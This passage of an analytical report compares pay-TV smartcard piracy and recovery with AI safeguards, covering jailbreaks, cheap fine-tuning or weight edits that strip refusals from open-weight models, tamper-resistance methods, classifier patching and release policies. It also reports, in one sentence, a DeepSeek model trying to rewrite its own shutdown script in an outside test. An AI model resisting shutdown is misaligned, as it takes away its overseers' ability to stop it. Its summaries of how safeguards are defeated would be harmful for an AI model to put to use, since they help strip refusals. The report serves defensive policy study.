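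Developers and testers publish much about these defences but hold back the parts that an attacker could use directly. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions and explained the training, but left out some details for security. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report and gave the full version to the companies. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, but does so to keep them out of models' training data.

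Keeping the exact wording of a jailbreak secret may protect a model only briefly. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. Many of these still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

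## Open-weight models, whose safeguards the user can remove

A pay-TV pirate who opened a smartcard had the operator's most important secret, but still depended on the operator's signal. In May 1994 Sky disabled every clone of its 07 card in one day by changing what it broadcast. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and needs nothing more from the developer, so the developer can't disable it by changing a signal or replacing a card.

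Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI put the previous version back. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop offering such a model, but existing copies keep working and people can share them. (The encryption on DVDs had a similar weakness, because its owners could not renew it.)

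An old copy of a model may become less useful for hacking once programmers have fixed the flaws it can find, but any instructions it could give for making a weapon would stay dangerous.

### What it takes to remove the refusals

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out its filters. To undo refusal training, the user has to train the model further or alter the weights directly.

Removing safeguards by further training is cheap, at least for small models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing protections failed within several hundred steps of further training, and often fewer. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.) The paper's heaviest attack used about 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip cost $4 an hour to rent, the whole attack would cost about $136, and a few hundred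 steps would cost only a few dollars. The largest open-weight models have several hundred times as many weights, so retraining one costs much more.

Most users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because thousands of altered models are already available to download. In November 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, found that an intruder had replaced its copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a publicly available version whose refusals somebody had removed. The altered model worked well enough to answer customers for about two days.

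Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares the original model with the altered version on three standard sets of harmful requests. The original refused 98 of 100, 304 of 313 and 198 of 240 requests, while the altered version refused one, two and none. The altered version did just as well as the original on tests of answering science questions and using software tools.

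The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Ready-made altered models reduce the need for skill, much as cloned cards did for people who could not have opened a smartcard. The report adds that attackers can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar hosted models, because providers might notice a search on the hosted models themselves.

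Retraining can also remove refusals from hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open weights on the ground that most companies let customers retrain their hosted models too. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found this weakness in OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as in an open-weight DeepSeek model. But a company that hosts the retrained model can inspect the training data, keep its classifiers running or withdraw the service, none of which it can do once a user has downloaded the weights.

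### An old jailbreak still works on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Some open-weight models are so easy to jailbreak that an attacker does not need to alter them. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports on FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model from China. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But three jailbreaks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

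Somebody had already published the most successful jailbreak on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. Using it took about 15 minutes, and it succeeded every time. The team needed about 45 minutes for the second jailbreak and 150 for the third, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Nobody can patch the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so Struppek and colleagues present the old jailbreak as an example of the risks of releasing weights. But this does not explain why the jailbreak still worked on a new model. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to resist it, because the jailbreak was already public. The team also ran its tests on DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with a known vulnerability, whereas Sky dropped its planned 08 card because it was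 almost identical to the broken 07.

Fixing the hole would still have been worthwhile because it would have stopped people who only copy jailbreaks from social media, though not anyone who downloaded V4-Pro and removed its refusals.

### A layered defence that the host has to run

A company that offers an open-weight model to the public can put its own safeguards around it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a lightweight way to do this without retraining the model. The system first marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. After the model writes an answer, the system checks that answer without the user's message and replaces it with a refusal if it classifies the text as harmful.

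The team tried 300 harmful requests on two small models, first with one fixed prompt for each and then with an automated attacker allowed ten attempts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Fixed prompt, no defence | Fixed prompt, layered defence | Ten attempts, no defence | Ten attempts, layered defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 9.7% | 74.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 4.0% | 47.7% | 11.7% |

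On fixed prompts, most of the benefit came from changing the prompt, which on its own cut the attack success rate to 18.3% on Qwen and 6.0% on Llama. Checking the answer lowered it further to the figures in the table. The check relies on the model recognising its own harmful text, which may be why the defence worked so much better on Llama. The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests, though ordinary users would see fewer false refusals than the test found, because it used questions written to sound dangerous. On those questions, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

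An earlier version applied the defence only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the team dropped the classifier and applied the defence to every request.

Reading the model's replies helped the attacker very little. In a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen model, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. This difference could be due to chance.

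The defence only works if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A company like Prime Intellect could use it to protect a public service with little extra computation. Someone who runs the model at home to misuse it would leave the defence out.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Protection against that person has to be in the weights themselves. In 2024 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attack while the developer is training the model. Its central measure is

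L(θ) = E[H(A(θ))]

Here θ is the model's weights, A is a simulated attack that retrains them, H measures how harmful the model is afterwards, and E is the average over many simulated attacks. Training adjusts the weights to minimize L, so that the model still refuses after someone retrains it. A second measure keeps the model's ordinary abilities from changing too much.

The paper described TAR as the first method to withstand its own demanding tests. But O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR resisted retraining poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They did not use it in their own experiments, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate.

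Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, altered the weights directly, without further training, which TAR's simulated attacks had not covered. They also tested SEAM, a 2025 method meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model's general abilities. For three standard sets of harmful requests, the table shows the share that a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered before and after the alteration.

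| Protection | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made little difference once the attacker stopped using the kind of attack it was built for. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. Elsewhere, the paper reports figures of 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench for what seems to be the same attack on TAR.

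Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the alteration worked, which favours the attacker. But ten well-chosen variants achieved, on average, about 85% of the success rate of all 96. The team also tested a remedy, adding this kind of alteration to the simulated attacks, and it reduced success rates by 10% to 20%.

They argue that both methods leave the model's harmful knowledge in place and only suppress its use. The pay-TV smartcard had the same problem, because it had to contain the secret that its casing protected.

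### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

1. A program looked for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training data.
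2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous topics.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, including many harmless documents about biology.

The team tested what the models had learned with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score about 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

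The team then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier protections. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid another protection, Circuit Breakers. An attacker who removes a model's refusals can use the knowledge it still has, but must find and supply any knowledge that the filter removed.

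The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can read it without a model, so the model adds little, though this is less reassuring if the person needs help understanding the text.

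These were small models, and the team did not try to make them competitive. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering or could work out missing facts from harmless material. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole field of science. It does less to make a model refuse harmful requests in general, and it may be hard to apply to hacking, which uses many of the same skills as defending a network.

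According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot has reason not to rely on refusals. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% of requests that used a simple jailbreak. We cannot tell from these rates whether the filtering worked, since a model may agree to help with an attack and still do it badly.

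### Testing a model without its safeguards

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retrain a model for harmful uses before releasing it, to learn how dangerous it would be without its safeguards. They can then compare the result with existing open-weight and hosted models to estimate how much danger the release would add. The framework calls this testing necessary because current protections typically fail when someone alters the weights.

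Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of retraining attacks before release. The results of such tests depend on how hard the testers try, since even a standard attack involves many choices about how to retrain the model. A developer in a hurry could choose badly and mistakenly conclude that the model was safe.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which models to release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model approved for the company's hosted service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will first test it without the filters that protect the hosted service.

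Such filters can make a large difference. About a week earlier, in a test by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them. But switching off the filters is a milder test than retraining the model to be harmful.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with others already available and puts it in one of three tiers.

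- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them under its standard procedure.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek must analyse the risks in more detail, add protections and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows that the danger is well below a set of critical thresholds.

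DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of L3 models. The ethics committee's members come from the company's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, though it can invite outside experts (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*).

The L1 rule also has a weakness. Whenever any company releases a stronger open-weight model, the standard for the next release rises, so the total danger could become large even if each model adds only a little.

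### The case for releasing weights

The comparison with existing models reflects the reasonable argument that the risk of releasing a model should be judged by what it adds to what people can already do. If a textbook or an older model contains the same information, withholding the new model prevents little harm and still denies people the benefits of open weights.

Open weights allow outside research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their models on a single consumer graphics card, and Kuo and colleagues could test TAR and SEAM only because they had the weights. Hosted models rarely allow such close inspection. DeepSeek also argues that open weights let network defenders run models on their own machines, and Moonshot says open weights help organisations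 check old software that gets little attention.

Open-weight models have also trailed the best hosted ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the usual gap at about six months. It argues that the gap gives people time to prepare for dangers that appear first in hosted models, though it still treats misuse by people as a concern.

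The gap only postpones the problem. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. If open-weight models also stay six to eight months behind in hacking, one with Mythos 5's hacking skills would arrive between December 2026 and February 2027, unless developers hold it back or manage to remove those skills first.

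## Recovery after a break: revocation, countermeasures and patches

General Instrument, Sky and DirecTV each had to shut pirates out again after a break while their paying customers went on watching. That is much easier if the designers have prepared for it. Kuhn made this case in a set of slides with the same title as a talk he gave in December 1997, listed in the University of Cambridge's *1997 seminars* (1997). Kuhn drew six lessons from pay-TV piracy. Three repeat his warnings that well-funded pirates soon open any chip, that flexible key management works better than obscure programming, and that computers will eventually restore scrambled analogue pictures. The others are about preparing for a break:

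- The designers of a large system must plan from the start for routine recovery, through countermeasures, new keys and replacement cards.
- The smartcards of the time were unsuitable for holding a secret that all the cards share.
- An operator has to watch the pirate market continuously and take pirate devices apart.

Kuhn was too pessimistic about chip security, since DirecTV's later cards seem to have resisted attack for years. His advice against sharing secrets across cards has held up better. If each card has different keys, the operator can cut off an opened card and its clones without affecting other subscribers.

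A clone can ignore an order to shut down, but it can't derive a new key that the operator has sent only to other cards. Getting that key to millions of legitimate cards is difficult because the channel carries only about ten messages a second.

### Changing ten million cards with 47 messages

EuroCrypt, a European system of the same generation as VideoCrypt, had an efficient solution built in from the start, according to *Copyright and DRM*. It arranged its keys in a tree. Each card had its own key and shared a second key with one other card. That pair shared a third key with another pair, and so on up to the master key, which every card held.

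Each level of the tree doubles the number of cards it can hold. Twenty-three levels cover about 8.4 million cards, so ten million cards need 24. To expel one card, the operator replaces the 24 keys above it, starting at the bottom.

1. It sends the new key for the pair to the expelled card's partner, encrypted with the partner's own key. This takes one message.
2. It sends the new key for the next level twice. One copy, encrypted with the key it has just replaced, reaches the partner. The other, encrypted with a key that has not changed, reaches the neighbouring pair.
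3. It repeats the second step up to the master key. The last message alone can reach about half of all subscribers.

The total is 1 + 2 × 23 = 47 messages, which matches Anderson's figure of fewer than fifty. At ten messages a second, the operator can send them in under five seconds. Sending the new key to ten million cards one at a time would take nearly 12 days.

Wallner (1999), in *Key Management for Multicast*, recommended the same kind of tree for sending encrypted data to many receivers over a network. In this example, each card stores only 25 keys, and expelled users gain nothing by pooling theirs. But a receiver needs each new key to read the next, so a noisy connection can delay the key change. A pay-TV operator would also have to repeat the messages for decoders that were switched off.

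Anderson points out two problems that the tree does not solve. A pirate card may contain keys from several subscribers, so it will keep working until the operator has expelled all of those subscribers. The operator also needs a way to find out whose keys the card contains, preferably without breaking into it.

### A pool of 300 keys

Kuhn proposed another arrangement, with 300 keys in ten rows of 30. Each card holds ten keys, one from each row. In normal use, the operator can reach every card by encrypting a new session key with each of the 30 keys in a single row.

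Suppose pirates open 20 cards and extract all their keys. Each card has a 1/30 chance of holding a particular key from a row, so the chance that none of the 20 holds it is (1 − 1/30)^20, or about 51%. The pirates therefore have about 49% of the keys in each row. The operator stops using those keys and sends the next session key encrypted with the roughly 150 that remain.

An honest card still works if even one of its ten keys is safe. It needs replacing only if the pirates have all ten, and the share of cards in that position is

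(1 − (1 − 1/30)^20)^10 ≈ 0.08%

For an operator with five million subscribers, that is about 4,200 cards. At $5 a card, replacing them would cost about $21,000, compared with $25 million for all five million.

The scheme becomes much less useful as pirates open more cards. The same formula gives about 13% for 50 opened cards and 71% for 100. Once pirates know how to open one card, others of the same design will probably cost less to open, so the operator has to act before they open many.

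### Broadcast encryption

Fiat and Naor's *Broadcast Encryption* (1993) states the problem in general terms. A station wants to send a secret to any chosen set of its subscribers, and the others may pool their keys to try to read it. A scheme is "k-resilient" if no group of up to k excluded subscribers can learn anything about the secret.

Their simplest scheme, for k = 1, has one key for each subscriber, which the station gives to everybody except that subscriber. If the station wants to exclude Anna, it encrypts the programme with Anna's key, which she doesn't have. If it also wants to exclude Ben, it encrypts the programme with both keys combined. Anna and Ben each lack one of the keys, but Anna has Ben's and Ben has Anna's, so they can defeat the scheme by sharing their keys.

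The station can prevent this by making a key for each pair of subscribers and giving it to everyone except that pair. With a million subscribers, that would take about 500 billion keys. Fiat and Naor avoided needing so many keys by dividing the subscribers into groups in many different ways. They chose the divisions so that, for any k pirates, at least one division puts each pirate in a different group. The station splits the secret into pieces and sends one piece through each division, using the simple scheme within each group. In the division that separates the pirates, none of them has a partner in the same group, so they can't get that piece, and they need every piece to recover the secret.

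In the main scheme in "Broadcast Encryption", the number of messages the broadcaster must send grows a little faster than k², where k is the largest number of cards that pirates can pool without breaking the scheme. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of subscribers and does not depend on how many people are entitled to watch. If the pirates have a random selection of cards rather than cards they chose, it grows only a little faster than k.

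Later designs removed the limit on colluders. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* describes methods in which the length of the message depends on how many receivers the station has expelled, not on how many of them collude.

### Tracing the source of a pirate decoder

Before expelling a subscriber, the operator has to know whose keys the pirates are using. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) presents schemes for this and suggests combining them with broadcast encryption. If no more than k subscribers supplied the keys in a pirate decoder, the schemes let the operator very probably identify at least one of them. Finding more can't be guaranteed, because one subscriber may have supplied all the keys.

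Naor and Pinkas later developed more efficient versions in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*. One arranges the keys in rows, as Kuhn's pool does, with 4k keys in each row. Every subscriber gets a random key from each row, and only the operator knows who has which. The operator works out which keys a captured pirate decoder uses by testing how it responds to different signals, without opening it. The suspect is the subscriber who has the most of those keys.

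This works because the k traitors must have supplied all the keys between them, so at least one of them supplied 1/k of the keys or more. An innocent subscriber has only a 1/(4k) chance of matching each key. With enough rows, an innocent subscriber is very unlikely to have the most marks.

The saving comes from ignoring decoders that work badly. Naor and Pinkas argued that few customers would pay for a decoder that failed for one minute in ten, so the operator does not need to trace it. The table gives their figures for a million subscribers and up to 1,000 traitors, with about a one in a thousand chance of accusing the wrong person. The more efficient schemes trace only decoders that can unscramble more than three-quarters of a programme.

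| Scheme | Keys held by each subscriber | Encrypted keys sent with each segment | Decryptions by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier scheme | 496 | 21,270,000 | 496 |
| Cheaper scheme, shortest broadcast | 53,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Cheaper scheme, compromise | 10,000 | 64,500 | 3 |
| Cheaper scheme, fewest keys per subscriber | 380 | 1,290,000 | 13 |

At eight bytes a key, the earlier scheme would have added about 170 megabytes to every segment of a programme. Even 53,000 keys would have been far too many for a smartcard of the time. But resisting 1,000 traitors is a demanding requirement. For 20 traitors, the number of opened cards in Kuhn's example, the formula gives about 1,060 keys per subscriber and only 80 encrypted keys per segment. Boneh, Sahai and Waters later designed a scheme that works against any number of traitors, and its broadcast grows as the square root of the number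 of subscribers.

The operator can trace one traitor, expel that subscriber and test the decoder again, repeating this until it stops working. Naor and Pinkas thought pirates would struggle to collect many sets of keys if subscribers had to register and prove their identity. They also noted that a dishonest operator could build a fake pirate decoder from an honest customer's keys and blame the customer.

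Pay-TV designers did not try to stop subscribers from passing on the programme itself, because running a pirate broadcasting station was expensive and risky. Cheap internet restreaming later undermined that assumption.

### When to strike, and what to keep in reserve

Anderson argues that an operator able to switch off a pirate's cards should first let the pirate build a substantial customer base. Meanwhile, the pirate may drive competitors out of business. When the operator then switches off the cards, many customers lose money at once, and others become less willing to buy from that pirate. But if the operator waits too long, the pirate may earn enough to hire better engineers and become a lasting problem.

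This reasoning could explain DirecTV's puzzling delay before Black Sunday.

Operators also learned to build features into cards and leave them unused until needed. Anderson compares this with banknotes, whose printers include several security features and reveal them one at a time. A pirate who copies only what a card currently does will miss a feature that has never been active. Control messages that ran as programs on the card gave operators a similar advantage, because the programs could exploit even an accidental timing difference between a genuine card and a clone.

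Some countermeasures targeted the pirates' customers. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from legitimate viewers, so the callers were people who had bought from the pirates.

### Closing accounts

Closing an account is the nearest equivalent to expelling a card for a hosted AI model. The provider doesn't need a key tree, because every request comes from an account, and it can refuse one account's requests without sending anything to other customers. It can also see which account used a jailbreak, so it has less need for traitor tracing.

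Someone who uses several accounts is harder to deal with. Naor and Pinkas's point about registration applies here too. A ban does little to stop a user who can open another account in a few minutes, so it works better when each account requires proof of identity.

Revoking a pay-TV card's keys also disables its clones. But closing an account doesn't stop other people from using the same jailbreak, so the AI provider also has to change its safeguards.

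### Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers could focus on recovering quickly from jailbreaks instead of trying to stop them all. They noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. Their experiment covered six kinds of jailbreak.

1. The team gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each kind.
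2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each kind, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The team retrained a classifier on the variations, together with ordinary harmless messages.
4. They tested it on new jailbreaks of the same kinds, and on altered versions that it had not seen.

With one example of each kind, retraining cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by 99.6% and of the altered versions by 93.6%. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the team added all the variations. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests.

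A simpler filter that looked for patterns in the text also did well against similar jailbreaks, but its effectiveness dropped more against the altered ones. Pay-TV countermeasures that exploited one bug in a clone had the same weakness, since pirates only had to fix that bug.

The team prepared the altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody was attacking the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew how the system responded might find ways to exploit it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is a large part of the work in practice.

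*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly a classifier goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the classifier every week on the latest requests, using its own labels as the correct answers. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Having people label all the earlier requests each week gave no better results.

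A classifier that learns from its own judgements can't learn from jailbreaks it doesn't recognise. For those, Piet and colleagues built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it, then combines the jailbreak with known harmful questions. If the model answers them, the system raises an alarm. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the weekly retrained classifier and raised more false alarms, but it caught some unfamiliar jailbreaks that the classifier had missed. The researchers thought it would be most useful for alerting human analysts.

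People shared these jailbreaks publicly in 2023, and the study assumed that nobody was adapting to the classifier. The results show that routine updates can keep up with gradual change, but they are weaker evidence of how updates would fare against a determined attacker.

Piet and colleagues also explain that a separate classifier is useful because it is small and a developer can update it much more often than a leading model. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Pay-TV operators separated the cheap, replaceable card from the expensive decoder for a similar reason.

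A pay-TV operator wrote its own countermeasures, whereas a developer using rapid response trains its classifier on material that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers who corrupt the examples used in retraining can make the updated classifier fail badly on a subject of their choice.

### How quickly a developer has to respond

A pay-TV operator could afford to lose a few weeks' subscriptions while it prepared a countermeasure. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause serious harm, since a later patch can't take the answer back. Rapid response works better where an attacker needs many answers over a long period. If OpenAI is right that making a biological weapon would take repeated help, a patch could still interrupt the project.

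Anderson's advice to let a pirate's business grow therefore applies poorly to dangerous jailbreaks. A developer might briefly watch a suspicious account to find others connected to it, but people could collect harmful answers in the meantime.

Bounties and private disclosure can give the developer a chance to fix a jailbreak before it spreads. Pay-TV operators often learned about a break later, by buying clones that pirates were already selling. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Someone who finds an unusual jailbreak and uses it quietly could escape notice for a long time.

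Once an AI developer knows about a problem, it can distribute a fix much faster than a pay-TV operator could replace its cards. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier 19 days after the US government's order, whereas DirecTV took about two years to replace its HU cards. A hosted model's provider also has less need to hide features for later use, because it can add new ones to its servers at any time.

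These fixes are less precise than revoking a key. Removing one card from EuroCrypt's tree did not affect any other subscriber's service. A retrained classifier may still miss variations of the jailbreak and may start blocking harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did for some programmers.

### No key to revoke in a set of weights

None of these methods lets a developer disable an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. The key tree and Kuhn's pool worked because a pirate card needed new keys to unscramble the next day's programmes, but downloaded weights keep working without new keys. The developer also can't send a signal to activate a hidden feature in them. Whoever runs the model can leave out a retrained classifier, and what the developer learns from bounties can improve only its next model.

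Tracing is of little use when a developer offers identical weights to everyone and lets them pass the files on. A company that gave its weights only to selected customers could put a different hidden mark in each copy. If a copy leaked, the mark might identify the customer responsible, but the company still could not switch off that copy.

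## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares the main pay-TV cases with DVD encryption and three AI models. Times run from each system's launch unless the table gives another starting point.

| Case | What became public | What stayed secret | Who held the device | Time to a usable break | How the defender recovered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCipher II, 1986 | The DES cipher | The decoder's software, until pirates copied it | Viewers | About a year | New decoders, from 1991 | Pirates altered about half the decoders, perhaps more |
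| Sky 07 card | Patents, then the card's function | Nothing pirates needed | Viewers | Function leaked in early 1993 | New card, May 1994 | Clones and free software |
| Sky 09 card, 1994 | The card's function | Nothing pirates needed | Viewers | About half a year | Countermeasures, then a new card | Clones and PC programs |
| Sky 10 card, 1995 | Little | The function, except from two pirates | Viewers | Months | Lawsuits and newer cards | Clones, but no free software |
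| DirecTV H card, 1996 | Software for altering it | The planned countermeasure | Viewers | Three years at most | Black Sunday, then new cards | Most pirates back within months |
| DirecTV Period 4 card, 2002 | Design notes | Keys, apparently | Viewers | None known by 2005 | Not needed | Held |
| Canal+ card | The card's code, in 1999 | Nothing pirates needed | Viewers | Months after the code appeared | Unclear | Counterfeits flooded Italy |
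| DVB cipher, 1994 | Its design, in 2002 | The control words | Viewers | Nine years after the leak | A successor that few adopted | Pirates shared control words instead |
| DigiCipher 2 | Little before 2016 | Most of the design | Viewers | More than 15 years | Unclear | One hacker broke it |
| DVD encryption, 1996 | Everything, in 1999 | Nothing | Viewers | Three years | Impossible | Free copying software |
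| Claude with the 2026 classifiers | The general design | Weights and exact rules | Anthropic | 30 hours for one serious jailbreak | Retrained classifiers | No universal jailbreak in the bounty programme |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | Many jailbreak techniques | Weights | SpaceXAI | $58 of automated search | Can patch its servers | Most expert combinations worked |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | The weights and a working jailbreak | Nothing an attacker needed | Anyone | 15 minutes | Impossible for downloaded copies | The jailbreak worked every time |

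The comparison with pay-TV is this report's own. The closest published comparison is by Williams-King and colleagues, who compare safety training with memory errors and with the internet's routing system, where a network operator can divert other people's traffic by announcing false routes. The routing system's designers did not plan for attackers, and rebuilding it now would be very expensive.

Public knowledge of a pay-TV system's design did not determine whether the system was defeated. Outsiders knew how DES worked from the start, and in 2002 they got the DVB cipher and the notes on DirecTV's fourth card, yet all three resisted attack for years. Canal+'s card was defeated within months because the published code contained everything needed to make a counterfeit. Viewers had the device in every case, so possession can't explain why some systems lasted longer than others. Better chips probably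 explain the difference.

A long record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since DigiCipher 2 eventually fell to one person using what Gerlinsky calls low-cost techniques.

### Honest customers and weak suppliers

Pay-TV operators and AI developers both have to stop a few people from misusing their services without driving away the rest. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe et al., 2003) compares copy protection with credit cards. Magnetic stripes were insecure, but card companies kept fraud below 0.1% of transaction volume by watching for suspicious purchases. Declining more purchases would have reduced fraud further, but the companies would have lost money by turning away good customers. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set a classifier's threshold.

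Breaks found by experts also spread in much the same way in pay-TV and AI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, pointed out that one person who breaks a scheme can write software that lets everyone else break it too. A jailbreak is easier to pass on than a cloned card, because it is only text. But a provider can block a well-known jailbreak on its servers, so the copies may stop working sooner than cloned cards do.

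Pay-TV operators could at least take the sellers to court, which may be harder for AI developers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that the American ban on bypassing copy protection probably doesn't cover a model's answers, which the provider hands to the user, or weights that anyone may download. Nobody has to bypass an access control to get either. Prosecutors could still charge someone who used an answer to commit a crime, but the harm might already be done.

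Attackers look for the supplier with the weakest security, and suppliers don't always mind if their security is weak. Makers of DVD players profited from customers who wanted to play discs from other regions, and lost nothing when their players' security failed. Kocher's company stopped auditing players because manufacturers wanted only a document showing that theirs was not the "least secure" on the market. AI developers may be similarly tempted to accept weak safeguards, since users dislike refusals and other people bear most of the harm from misuse. A public ranking of safeguards will help only if ranking low has consequences for the company.

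Secrecy gave pay-TV operators time, most clearly with Sky's 10 card, and it gives some AI defences a modest advantage. How much it helps depends heavily on what the defender keeps secret. Kocher and colleagues considered hidden marks in films that would tell a recorder not to copy them. Every recorder would need a detector, and somebody would eventually take one apart. A program could then keep making small changes to a film until the detector no longer found the mark. They doubted that anyone could make such a mark secure, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes similar limits for marks on AI-generated material.

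An attacker who stole a copy of an AI classifier would have the same opportunity to practise, so a theft would harm Anthropic much more than publishing the general design did.

### DVD encryption, which nobody could renew

Film studios refused to release their best films on DVD without copy protection, so the electronics industry added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. *Copyright and DRM* calls the result an object lesson in how not to do it. The key had 40 bits, to satisfy American export rules, but the design was so poor that the effective length was only 16 bits, which gave 65,536 possibilities instead of about 1.1 trillion.

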